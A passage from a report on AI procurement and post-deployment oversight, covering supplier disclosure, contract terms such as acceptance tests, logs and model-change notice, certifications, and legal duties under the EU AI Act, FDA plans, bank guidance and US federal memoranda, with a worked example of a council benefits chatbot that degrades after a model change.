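Federal agencies have more money but a similar shortage. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), some officials reported difficulty getting data scientists to evaluate suppliers' proposals. The review covered 13 purchases, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*, and found that agencies were not regularly recording what they had learned. Officials at four agencies, including the Department of Defense, said their policies did not require it, the news site FedScoop reports. When one team works out a good testing requirement, the next team may therefore have to start from scratch.

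### What British security agencies could and could not learn

Powell and Oswald found many of the same gaps at security agencies as in cities, even though security agencies can keep a supplier's answers secret and have strong reasons to insist on them. They interviewed 28 people from government, industry and universities between June and September 2023 and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives.

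One government interviewee called the origin of training data the "biggest issue" with AI from outside suppliers. An agency that doesn't know where the data came from can't rule out that someone has tampered with it or that the supplier had no right to use it. Suppliers held back this information because of concerns about copyright and trade secrets. Agencies also had trouble finding out which other companies had contributed to a product and who else was using the same model. Some agencies buy products from large technology companies with which they have no working relationship, and then have to gather all the evidence themselves.

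This comparison suggests that public-records laws are only part of the reason US suppliers disclose so little. British suppliers could answer in confidence and still withheld information. The British agencies asked more sensitive questions, though, and neither study measured how much suppliers told buyers in private.

Interviewees said it helps if government staff can visit a supplier and see how it works. It also helps if the supplier has an employee with security clearance, who can discuss the intended use openly, because this makes it easier to find out whether the product is suitable. They also valued independent results from tests under operational conditions, which a supplier can't fully reproduce itself. Unlike a completed form, all of these let the buyer question or check a claim. A city could arrange a visit or an independent test too, though it might struggle to justify the cost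 for a small purchase.

The interviewees were no more confident than the US cities about judging what they received. One academic said that the people in government who acquire these technologies "do not have the necessary qualifications". Another interviewee complained that a supplier can simply write an opinion on a model card. Agencies had not settled whether a supplier's refusal to name its data sources should count against it. Reviewers may hesitate to approve a system that nobody fully understands. Boards with the right mix of skills may not have time to examine every product.

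Powell and Oswald propose a more demanding system card and stronger contract terms. Their report gives less detailed evidence about current practice than the US studies do. It often attributes a point to a single interviewee without giving the number who agreed. The interviews also date from 2023, when many agencies had little experience of buying generative AI.

### Private buyers

Little published research describes what private companies ask their AI suppliers or what the suppliers tell them. In *The hidden fragility of AI supply chains*, Gözüküçük-Ugurlu writes that purchasing teams rely heavily on contract language and existing relations with large suppliers, while legal teams are reassured by stronger clauses on intellectual property and compensation. In this account, companies pay too little attention to the other firms a product depends on. This matches what the public buyers reported,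 but it is one practitioner's opinion, given without data. *Frontier AI Auditing* says only in general terms that people choosing an AI system typically combine the developer's own assessments with those of outside organisations.

Private buyers could be better or worse off than cities. A company may learn more because it can sign a confidentiality agreement, and the supplier's competitors can't read the answers through a public-records request. But a company usually doesn't have to hold an open competition or publish what it buys, so outsiders have less chance to notice when it accepts a poor answer. Hospitals may provide the first proper comparison, because the American Hospital Association sent its 2025 questionnaire, which included questions about the information available on AI tools, to both public and private hospitals.

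## Contracts, access rights and certificates for purchased AI

Suppliers often provide little evidence when buyers ask for it. A contract can require them to provide it and let the buyer check it, but many contracts do neither. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud through MiDAS, its system for processing unemployment benefits. According to the Federation of American Scientists, neither the original $52 million contract for MiDAS nor the $78 million agreement for its replacement had meaningful terms on transparency, bias testing or independent audits of performance.

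The Federation argues that such terms could have exposed the system's 93% false-positive rate. If that rate means that 93 of every 100 accusations were wrong, a caseworker who rechecked 20 of them would almost certainly have found more than a dozen mistakes. But a right to audit would have helped only if the state had used it.

### What each instrument shows, and for how long

| Instrument | What it can establish | When the evidence expires |
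|---|---|---|
| System card | What the supplier and buyer know about the whole system | When the model, the data or the use changes |
| Acceptance test | How one version performs on the buyer's own cases | When the version changes or new cases differ from the old ones |
| Logs | What the system did in a particular case | When somebody deletes them |
| Audit | Whether the supplier's records and practices match its claims | When those practices change |
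| Incident notice | That something the contract defines as an incident has happened | It remains true, but it covers only that incident |
| Notice of a model change | That earlier test results may no longer apply | At the next change |
| SOC 2 Type II report | Whether the supplier's security controls worked over a past period | It covers nothing after that period |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether an organisation has a working system for managing AI | After three years, with yearly checks in between |

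Only the acceptance test directly measures how well the product does the job the buyer needs done. The other instruments mostly help the buyer interpret the test result, notice when it no longer applies, or respond if it is bad.

### A system card that supplier and buyer fill in together

Powell and Oswald designed their system card for British security agencies that buy AI from industry. The completed card serves as an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Powell and Oswald wanted to avoid the weaknesses of model cards, which are short and familiar but often fail to separate claims from evidence, and of formal assurance arguments, which connect every claim to its evidence but take a lot of work to write and are hard to read.

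The process works roughly as follows:

1. The buyer decides who will fill in the card and who will assess it, and keeps the two roles separate.
2. Without the supplier, the buyer records who will use the system, for what purpose and on what legal basis. It also explains why AI is better than the alternatives.
3. Together, the buyer and supplier list which organisation carried out each stage of development, with a contact at each. They record where the data, hardware, computing power and models came from.
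4. They add evidence on performance and security, and explain why they chose each measure. The buyer usually has to run some tests itself.
5. They describe how the project dealt with fairness, transparency, accountability, empowerment and privacy.
6. They plan staff training, monitoring, a way for users to report errors, and dates for future reviews.
7. Reviewers assess the evidence. One interviewee suggested a board with technical, legal and ethical expertise that would advise a senior officer. A summary at the front can mark areas of concern in red or amber.

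The buyer should revise the card whenever the supplier updates or retrains the system, and at the regular reviews. This could be a heavy burden, because a buyer whose supplier releases an update every two weeks would have to revise the card 26 times a year. A sensible compromise would be to repeat only the performance tests after small updates and review the whole card after large ones.

The card was an untested proposal when Powell and Oswald published it in January 2024, and their main recommendation was to try it on real systems. It also depended on guidance that nobody had yet written about what counts as good evidence. In a later summary for the UK government's collection of assurance techniques, they acknowledge that the method depends on expertise, staff time and supplier cooperation, all of which their interviewees had found hard to get.

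They therefore want contracts to support the card. "Contract is king," a police lawyer told them. They suggest terms such as audits and spot checks, which an independent body could carry out while a trusted third party holds the supplier's confidential material. They also suggest saving dated copies of a system so that investigators can examine the version that caused harm.

### Acceptance tests, logs and notice

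An acceptance test lets the buyer reject a product after trying it. The City of San Francisco's *RFP 232 Attachment C Draft City Contract Terms*, written for online software in general, gave the city a period to test whether a product meets its specifications and runs without failure. For AI, this protects the buyer only if the specifications include accuracy, because otherwise a chatbot that gives wrong answers could still pass.

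The contract needs to specify the test cases, the scoring method and the pass mark. It should also allow for chance, because a product with a true accuracy of exactly 90% will fail a test with a 90% pass mark nearly half the time. The supplier can fairly ask for a margin, and the buyer can reduce the margin needed by using more test cases.

Logs let the buyer reconstruct what happened while the product was in use. Useful logs record the time, the model version, the input, the sources the system consulted and the output. Early in 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, published a draft contract clause on AI, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which it has since revised. The draft required the system to summarise its intermediate steps, show which model handled a request and link to its sources. It also required suppliers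 to keep relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. A buyer that expects problems to emerge later, such as a benefits appeal after a year, needs to keep logs for longer, but then it must also protect more personal data.

Audit clauses differ in what they let the buyer examine. A checklist for criminal-justice agencies from the Council on Criminal Justice (2026) includes a right to audit a supplier's data practices and a request for evidence of bias testing. An audit of data practices could reveal that a supplier had trained its model on police records without permission, but it would not show how often the model was wrong.

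How useful an incident clause is depends on how it defines an incident. GSA's draft gave suppliers 72 hours to report an incident, but took its definition from federal information-security law. Under that definition, a supplier would have to report a stolen database but probably not a month of wrong answers about pensions. A buyer could also require a report in other cases, such as when ten people receive the same seriously wrong advice.

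Notice of a model change is of limited use unless the buyer can test the new model. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy GSA's combination of notice, access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer. The buyer also needs a remedy if the new model does worse, such as the right to stay on the old version for a time or to leave without a penalty. The California Courts' *GenAI Contract Provisions* go further in one respect by letting the court order a contractor to stop supplying generative AI that it introduced without reporting it. Such a term would help the cities that could not switch off AI features in software they already used.

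The right to leave a contract matters most when the supplier refuses to fix a problem. Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement* (2026) warns against contracts of five years or more with no affordable exit, and recommends a short first term with renewal based on performance. The buyer must also be able to take its data. GSA's draft required suppliers to provide tools for exporting conversation histories and uploaded documents in a form that another system could read. It also required them to delete all government data, including logs, when the contract ended, so an agency that forgot to export its logs first could lose its evidence about past mistakes.

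### SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's examination of a service company's controls. It always covers security and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report assesses the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also tests whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year.

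Buyers can accept a SOC 2 report in place of their own audit. A contract template from Aona AI allows this, but also lets the customer ask for further evidence about controls specific to AI. That evidence is important because a SOC 2 report may show that a supplier promptly removes former employees' access to customer data, but it doesn't include a chatbot's error rate. The report may also exclude the company that runs the underlying model, so the buyer should check which services and companies it covers.

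If a report covers January to December 2025 and the buyer reads it in July 2026, it provides no evidence about the previous six months. Suppliers sometimes fill such a gap with a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but the letter is only the supplier's own claim.

ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard described earlier, concerns how an organisation sets policies for AI, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects problems. An outside certification body audits the organisation, issues a certificate that lasts three years and usually checks the organisation again each year. **The certificate covers the organisation's processes, not the performance of a product.** A certified supplier may have a good procedure for measuring errors and still sell a chatbot that gets 15% of answers wrong. The certificate may also cover only part of the company.

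Powell and Oswald's template lists ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of an international standard on AI security. This is too generous, because a certificate is some evidence that a supplier manages its risks in an orderly way, but not that a particular system can resist an attack. A buyer can learn more by asking for the records that a certified process should produce, such as the latest risk assessment and monitoring results for the product. If the supplier cannot provide them, the certificate is much less useful to the buyer.

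### Which published terms are in force

Most published AI clauses are not binding until a buyer and supplier put them in a contract. The US federal rules are the main exception among these examples.

| Terms | Status | Who has to follow them |
|---|---|---|
| GSA clause on large language models | In force since 19 October 2026 | Suppliers whose GSA contracts include it |
| OMB memorandum M-25-22 | Federal policy since 2025 | Federal agencies when they buy AI |
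| EU model clauses for buying AI | Optional; published in 2023 and since updated | Parties that adopt them |
| GovAI Coalition vendor agreement | Optional | Parties that adopt it |
| Australian government model clauses | Optional | Parties that adopt them |

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), gives instructions to agencies, so a supplier has to comply only with what an agency writes into the contract. The memorandum does not cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally, so it probably does not apply when, for example, a consultant uses a chatbot to help draft a report for an agency.

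GSA revised its clause twice. The early draft applied to all AI. A June version narrowed the scope but, according to PubKGroup (2026), still included advance notice of material changes and the government's right to evaluate the system. GSA issued the final text as a deviation from its regulations, which let it act before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The final clause covers purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A chatbot would normally qualify, but a conventional risk score like the hospital's deterioration tool would not. The clause also overrides conflicting supplier terms that users are asked to accept with a click.

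GSA's early draft shows how such rights might work and where they can fail. Before replacing a model, the supplier had to make a "reasonable effort" to give the government access to its successor for 30 days if it was a major version or 15 days if it was a minor one, but the draft did not define "major" or "minor". The supplier also had seven days to report a change that materially worsened the model's truthfulness or safeguards. The seven days began only when the supplier identified the problem, so a supplier that never tested its model might never have to report anything.

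The draft's right to test was stronger than its terms on model changes. The government could assess the deployed system "at any time using its own benchmarks" and keep its questions secret, and the supplier had to provide the tools to automate this testing. An agency and supplier could agree to weaken the terms on model changes in an individual order, but the draft did not let them weaken the right to test in the same way. Zava's account indicates that the final clause kept notice, access to the successor and buyer-run tests.

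The optional templates give buyers a starting point. The EU clauses published in 2023 came in separate versions for high-risk and other systems. Powell and Oswald describe terms on data, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity, and note that a British buyer would need to adapt them to its own contract law. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency offers two sets of clauses for different kinds of purchase and tells buyers to tailor them to the risks. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* points out that suppliers may have to change how they keep records before they can prove compliance in an audit.

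The GovAI Coalition describes its vendor agreement as a legal addendum, which an agency can attach to its usual contract. The City of San José's *GovAI Coalition Templates and Resources* (2025) offers the agreement in a form that agencies can customise. This makes it easier to adopt, but two cities that use it may have quite different rights. A city that borrows another's contract should therefore read the clauses rather than rely on the template's name.

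### A council's chatbot, six months later

Suppose a council buys a chatbot that advises residents on benefits, which the supplier built on another firm's language model. Before accepting it, the council's advisers write a test of 400 questions with correct answers. The contract sets a minimum score of 90%, and the chatbot gets 368 right, or 92%. Residents then ask it about 3,000 questions a month.

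After six months the developer retires the model and the supplier switches to its successor. The new model's answers are more clearly written, but they often wrongly state that people with £10,000 in savings cannot claim a benefit with a £16,000 savings limit. Overall accuracy falls to 85%, and wrong answers rise from 240 a month to 450.

The table shows what the council can learn, assuming it takes three months to act if it relies on complaints.

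| What the council has | What it learns | Extra wrong answers before it acts |
|---|---|---|
| No notice and no test set | Complaints have increased | About 630 |
| Notice only | The model changed on a known date | Up to 630 |
| A test set that it reruns every month | Accuracy has fallen from 92% to 85%, but not why | Up to 210 |
| Notice, early access and a test set | The successor is worse, before residents use it | None |

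Complaints are a weak signal here. If one wrong answer in 50 leads to a complaint, the number of complaints per month rises from about five to nine. Even with the old model, you would see nine or more complaints by chance in about one month out of 18.

Notice gives the council a reason to check the chatbot, but a quick check may not be enough to tell whether its accuracy has fallen. Suppose an adviser asks 20 questions and gets three wrong answers. A chatbot that was still 92% accurate would get three or more wrong in about one in five such checks.

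The result is much clearer with the retained test set. Suppose 44 of the 400 answers change from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. A split this uneven would rarely occur by chance (p < 0.001). The score also falls to 340 (85%), which breaches the 90% minimum. At three minutes per answer, an adviser would need 20 hours to score the whole test.

Test sets also go out of date. When benefit rates change in April, the advisers must update the correct answers, or they will mark the chatbot wrong when it gives the new rates. They should also add questions on new schemes. To keep the comparison fair, the council can score the old and new models on the same updated set while both are available.

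Logs would let the council search for questions about savings, find the affected conversations and correct the advice, although they would not prevent the first wrong answer. The council could contact residents directly only if they had signed in or left their details. Without logs, it could do little more than publish a general correction and hope the right people saw it. If the logs also recorded the model version, the council could work out when the problem began even without notice.

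The council's next step depends on its right to refuse the new model. With 30 days of early access, it can ask the supplier to fix the savings error while residents keep using the old model. The council should describe the type of error without handing over the test questions. If the supplier cannot fix it in time, the council can send all questions about savings to a human adviser.

The council cannot make the developer keep the old model running. If the old model disappears on day 30 and the new one still fails the test, refusing the new model means switching off the chatbot. In that case, the contract should let the council stop paying. Otherwise it would pay for both the unused chatbot and the staff who replace it.

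### Small buyers and borrowed models

A small council may not be able to get these terms. Zava recommends GSA's structure to private buyers but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied reported little leverage over AI suppliers. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail. For a ready-made product, it suggests that buyers compare the supplier's standard licence with their needs to find the gaps.

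The buyer can fill some of those gaps without the supplier's help. If the licence allows testing, the council can write its own test questions and put them to the chatbot as any user would. If the chatbot appears on the council's own website, the council may also be able to record the questions and answers. These two measures would provide most of the protection in the example above. Early access to the new model and the right to leave require the supplier's agreement.

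Pooled purchasing could help with those. The GovAI Coalition and the purchasing company Pavilion run a free hub of contract templates and cooperative agreements, according to Cities Today's *GovAI Coalition and Pavilion introduce AI contract hub*. Pavilion promises stronger collective bargaining power in *AI Contract Hub from GovAI Coalition* but gives no example of a buyer that obtained better terms. The federal government's OneGov programme has clearer results on price. Konkel (2026) reports significant discounts on software licences and pilots until September 2028 in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*. These discounts do not show that agencies also gained better rights to test or audit.

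The history of GSA's clause gives some indirect evidence that a buyer's size helps. A very large buyer could impose terms that override the suppliers' own. Even so, GSA made changes that industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). Researchers could find out whether pooling works for smaller buyers by comparing the testing, notice and exit rights in pooled contracts with those in contracts that similar councils negotiated alone.

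Sharing tests would save buyers time. If 20 councils bought the same chatbot and divided the scoring equally, each would spend one hour on a test instead of 20. They would still need separate questions about local schemes, and a question set shared among 20 councils is more likely to reach the supplier. The UK's AI Security Institute already does a kind of shared testing for general-purpose models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. It tested them in areas critical to security, so a council could not use the results to judge whether a chatbot handles savings limits correctly.

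Independent assessors can provide expertise that a small buyer lacks. The *Procurement language generator*, a template for buying algorithms, recommends that the buyer pay the auditor, so that the auditor's income does not depend on the supplier. A confidentiality agreement can protect the supplier's trade secrets. Having the buyer pay is sound, but a council that cannot afford a data scientist may struggle to pay an auditor. Councils that use the same version of a system could share the fee.

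Assessors also need access. Drawing on workshops with AI companies and outside evaluators, Hurel and colleagues report that developers restrict access for fear of theft or misuse, while evaluators lack the information they need. This makes it much harder to examine a model's internal workings or training data. It matters less for the council's main question, because an assessor can measure the accuracy of benefits advice by asking questions and checking the answers.

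The supplier may have little control over the model it uses. The National Law Review warns that the model developer's terms may conflict with what the customer needs. It recommends that customers have the right to approve the supplier's subcontractors and receive notice of changes, and that the supplier accept responsibility for what its subcontractors do. But a supplier that gets 14 days' notice from the developer cannot give the council 30 days. The supplier can promise to pass on the notice immediately, test the new model before switching and keep a fallback model ready.

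A supplier can gain more control by running its own copy of a model whose parameters are public, because it then decides when to replace that copy. But the model's developer may never have heard of the supplier, so it is difficult to pass contract duties down to the developer. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called such duties in GSA's second draft unworkable. The final clause defines a subcontractor as a firm that supplies something in connection with the contract and handles government data, so a developer that only published a model for download would probably have no duties under the clause.

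In that case the supplier is the only company the buyer can hold responsible, which is reasonable because the supplier can test the finished chatbot. Some suppliers may raise their prices or refuse to guarantee a minimum accuracy. A refusal before the council signs is useful because the council can still choose another product, limit the chatbot to simple questions or keep its human advisers.

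## Legal duties once a system is in use, and evidence of compliance

A law can place the same duties on every supplier and deployer, whereas a contract binds only those who sign it, and small buyers often can't get the terms they want. The EU AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed such law. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an issue paper from a Brussels research centre, explains that the Act adjusts its requirements to the risk of each use. The duties that matter most after deployment apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants and AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale.

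The hospital's deterioration tool would probably be high-risk, because EU device law usually requires an outside assessment of software that guides treatment. The council's benefits chatbot probably would not be high-risk, as long as it only explains the rules and plays no part in deciding claims.

### What the AI Act requires of supplier and hospital

| Duty | Who has it | What they must do | Main limit |
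|---|---|---|---|
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Supplier | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, under a written plan | Much of the data belongs to deployers |
| Monitoring in use (Article 26) | Deployer | Monitor the system on the basis of the supplier's instructions, and report risks | The instructions may ask for little |
| Logs (Article 26) | Deployer | Keep automatic logs for at least six months | Covers only logs under the deployer's control |
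| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Mainly the supplier | Report to a national authority, normally within 15 days | Somebody has to recognise the incident |
| Supply chain (Article 25) | Supplier and the firms whose models or components it uses | Agree in writing on information and technical access | The deployer is not a party |

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72* requires the supplier to evaluate whether its system still complies with the Act, including its accuracy requirements. A supplier therefore can't rely indefinitely on a study done before the sale. But the data it must analyse "may be provided by deployers", which does not oblige a hospital to send anything.

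The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, here the hospital, to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use and, "where relevant", inform the supplier. Suppose the instructions tell the hospital to check once a week that every patient has a score, and it does so for two years while the tool's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%. Its staff have followed the instructions, but nobody has counted the missed deteriorations and the supplier has not been told of any problem. The supplier would arguably be in breach, because its monitoring must produce data good enough to evaluate compliance. Instructions that named the outcome to count and how often to report it would have prevented the problem.

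If the hospital runs the tool on its own computers, it controls the logs and must keep them. If the tool is a network service, the supplier may hold the logs, and the Act also requires suppliers to keep the logs they control. Neither rule entitles the hospital to a copy of the supplier's logs, so it needs a contract term that does.

A deployer with "reason to consider" that normal use may present a risk must tell the supplier or distributor and the authority, and stop using the system. This protects patients, but it also gives hospitals an incentive not to look closely for problems. It is unclear whether a control chart that passes its limit counts as "reason to consider" that there is a risk. A hospital also can't be sure that the law allows it to restrict the tool for a week while it investigates, rather than stop using it.

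### Reporting a serious incident

Under the Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines for reporting them, which run from the day the supplier or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The supplier usually has at most 15 days to report, but only 10 after a death and 2 after a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

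Suppose an employer discovers that its purchased screening tool has been unlawfully rejecting applicants over 50. The report would then travel as follows:

1. The employer immediately informs the supplier, then the importer or distributor and the authority.
2. The supplier establishes whether the tool probably caused the incident, and reports to the authority within 15 days.
3. The supplier investigates, assesses the risk and corrects the fault. It must inform the authority before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could hide the cause.
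4. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

An employer that can't reach the supplier takes on the supplier's reporting duties. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, by the law firm Freshfields, this includes cases where the supplier does not answer within 24 hours. The 24-hour limit comes from draft guidance that the Commission published for consultation.

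The weakness is that the employer has to discover the incident. No single rejection reveals age discrimination, so someone has to compare rejection rates between age groups. An employer that never does this may never become aware of an incident, in which case the 15 days never start. GSA's draft contract clause had the same flaw.

For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of fundamental-rights breaches, because device law already covers deaths and injuries. If the deterioration tool missed a patient who then died, the hospital and supplier would report it through the existing system for devices. However, a single miss is weak evidence of a fault. Article 72 concerns performance over time, so it is better suited to detecting a gradual decline.

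### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The rules for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The postponed rules include Articles 25 and 26.

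Suppliers' monitoring and reporting duties under Articles 72 and 73 probably begin when the rules that determine which systems are high-risk take effect. Both articles concern only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed those rules. It did not postpone the separate chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date incident reporting came into force. That date is correct on a literal reading but of little practical use.

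The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards, slow appointment of national authorities and a heavier compliance burden than expected. A system that conforms to the standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management at organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

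The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The amendment removed that power and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. That leaves the supplier of a hiring tool three months to use it. A supplier that waits for the template will probably have to design its data collection in a hurry, and may then choose whatever its software already records.

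Guidance on serious incidents was due by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced draft guidance and a reporting template on 26 September and invited comments on how the new reports would fit with those under other laws.

Some products could stay outside these duties for years, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the European Union's amending regulation, the exemption covers the whole type and model, even if the supplier has sold only one unit by then. If the deterioration tool first goes on sale in May 2028, a private hospital could buy the same design in 2031, and neither the supplier nor the hospital would have duties under the Act's high-risk rules. Suppliers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030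 in any case.

The exemption depends on whether the supplier changes the tool's design, but a tool can fail without a design change if the patients change. A model left unchanged stays exempt even if its accuracy falls every year, while a supplier that redesigns it to restore its accuracy may lose the exemption. This matters less for medical tools, because device law has its own requirements for monitoring after sale, but hiring tools may have no equivalent.

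### When a change creates a new system, and a new supplier

The Act uses a different test, "substantial modification", for systems already under the high-risk rules. A change after sale is substantial if the supplier did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose the system was assessed for. The system then needs a new assessment. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the supplier planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial.

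For the deterioration tool, a yearly retraining described in the original file would not be a substantial change, but replacing the language model that reads nurses' notes might be one if the file didn't mention it. The supplier has to test the new model to find out whether it affects compliance, so a supplier that runs no test can too easily conclude that nothing important has changed.

A buyer can also become the supplier in law if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or gives another system a purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, a hospital might become the supplier if it starts using its ward tool to decide which emergency patients to admit. A council could too if it had its benefits chatbot recommend which claims to refuse.

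The original supplier must then help the new one. The amendments specify that this includes sharing enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. But the duty does not apply if the original supplier clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The chatbot's supplier could put this in its terms of sale, and the council would then have to meet a supplier's duties without the original supplier's documents.

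Under a separate rule, a supplier of a high-risk system and the company that provides its model or components must agree in writing on what information, access and help the supplier needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, even if anyone can download them. A breach of either duty now carries a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for smaller companies.

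Suppliers told Kuehnert and colleagues that they could not get information from the developers of their models. These rules address that problem, but the hospital benefits only indirectly because it has no right to see the agreement. If the developer changes its model, the hospital will find out only if the developer tells the supplier and the supplier tells the hospital. Whether the supplier does so depends on the instructions for use or the contract.

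### Device updates approved in advance in the US

Since 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer applying to sell a medical device to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to the device. The FDA reviews the plan with the application, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. Conteh and colleagues describe this as a move from relying only on evaluation before sale towards assessing performance continuously.

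Under FDA guidance, a plan has three parts. It describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The changes must not alter the device's intended use.

The maker of the deterioration tool might plan to retrain it every year. It would test each new version on 1,000 deteriorations, 200 from each of five hospitals, and release the version only if it caught at least 80% of them and raised no more false alarms than the previous one. To extend the tool to children, the maker would need to go back to the FDA.

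This is much better than a promise to update responsibly, because the manufacturer commits to a pass mark before it knows the result. But the pass mark applies to the average across hospitals. The version that caught 830 might have caught 175 of 200 at each of four hospitals and 130 of 200 at the fifth. The update would have followed the approved plan exactly, yet the tool would miss 35% of deteriorations at the fifth hospital. The plan could require a minimum at every test site, but that still wouldn't show how well the tool works at a hospital outside the test.

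The manufacturer gives the FDA and users much more information than it gets back, and it should tell users about each update. US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, but they have no general duty to send the manufacturer patient outcomes. A plan for changes does not help if the manufacturer makes no changes, and only monitoring would show that a planned retraining is due.

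The wider US system for hospital AI has a similar gap. Conteh and colleagues reviewed 22 studies and the federal rules, and found no single body with authority over a system's whole life. The FDA concentrates on devices before sale, while other agencies deal with health records, payment, privacy and misleading claims. Conteh and colleagues list weak surveillance after sale as one of four critical gaps. Their conclusion is plausible, although they developed their classification of gaps during the analysis and registered their protocol only after extracting the data.

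### Banks' duties for models they buy

US bank regulators put the main responsibility on the buyer long before the AI Act. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, meaning the losses that can follow from wrong or misused models. Banks were to check that each model's design was sound, monitor it continually, compare its predictions with what happened, and review it at least once a year.

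The guidance applied the same principles to purchased models. A bank should obtain evidence from the supplier on how it built and tested the model and where the model might fail. If the supplier would not reveal its code, the bank should rely more on tests of the model's outputs. It should also monitor the model's results using the bank's own outcomes, keep enough knowledge in-house to understand the product, and plan for when the supplier stops supporting it.

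Suppose a bank uses a purchased credit model to approve 2,000 loans with an average predicted default risk of 5%. It expects 100 defaults and gets 140. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap if the defaults were independent, so the bank has good reason to tighten its lending or adjust the predictions. The bank can discover the gap without the supplier's help, a strength of the design that would carry over to hospitals.

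The bank is less able to find the cause, since the supplier may keep the training data and code secret. The guidance did not bind suppliers directly, so a bank could only negotiate or buy elsewhere. It also did not require a bank to tell the supplier's other customers about a fault. Twenty banks with the same faulty model might each take a year to discover the fault, and the supplier might hear from only one or two of them.

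In 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a revised version that excludes generative AI and AI agents. It still covers conventional credit scores, but not a chatbot that answers customers' questions about mortgages. The 2011 guidance already fitted such systems poorly because it defined a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates. Still, the most developed set of expectations for purchased models no longer applies to the products that banks find hardest to inspect. Banks remain responsible for managing their suppliers, but general supplier management doesn't give them a way to measure whether a chatbot's answers are getting worse.

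### Federal agencies under OMB M-25-21

OMB memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to monitor some of their AI. Rao and colleagues cite it as the source of agencies' continuous monitoring requirements. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing.

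An agency must test a high-impact system before use, assess its likely impact, monitor its performance and adverse effects, train operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. Monitoring should be able to detect changes in the system, its data and the setting in which staff use it. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place, and must stop using any system that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for instance if meeting it would seriously obstruct critical operations.

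Under the memorandum, an agency that buys a system without getting access to its code, model or data must test it in other ways, such as by sending questions to the service and examining the answers, as the council did with its chatbot. But the memorandum applies to agencies, not suppliers, so a supplier has to give an agency logs or notice of a new model only if their contract requires it. Agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but they do not have to publish the monitoring results.

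The best-documented review of federal compliance, published by GAO in December 2023, covers those inventories under earlier rules. GAO reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only five of the 20 had provided complete information for every use, and the other 15 inventories had gaps or errors. These figures don't measure monitoring, and agencies may have improved since. But an agency can't monitor a system it has not recorded, so the figures are a reason to be cautious about any claim that agencies monitor all their high-impact systems.

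### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is a rare case in which outsiders have measured compliance with a duty that continues while a system is in use. Employers that screen candidates with an automated tool must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

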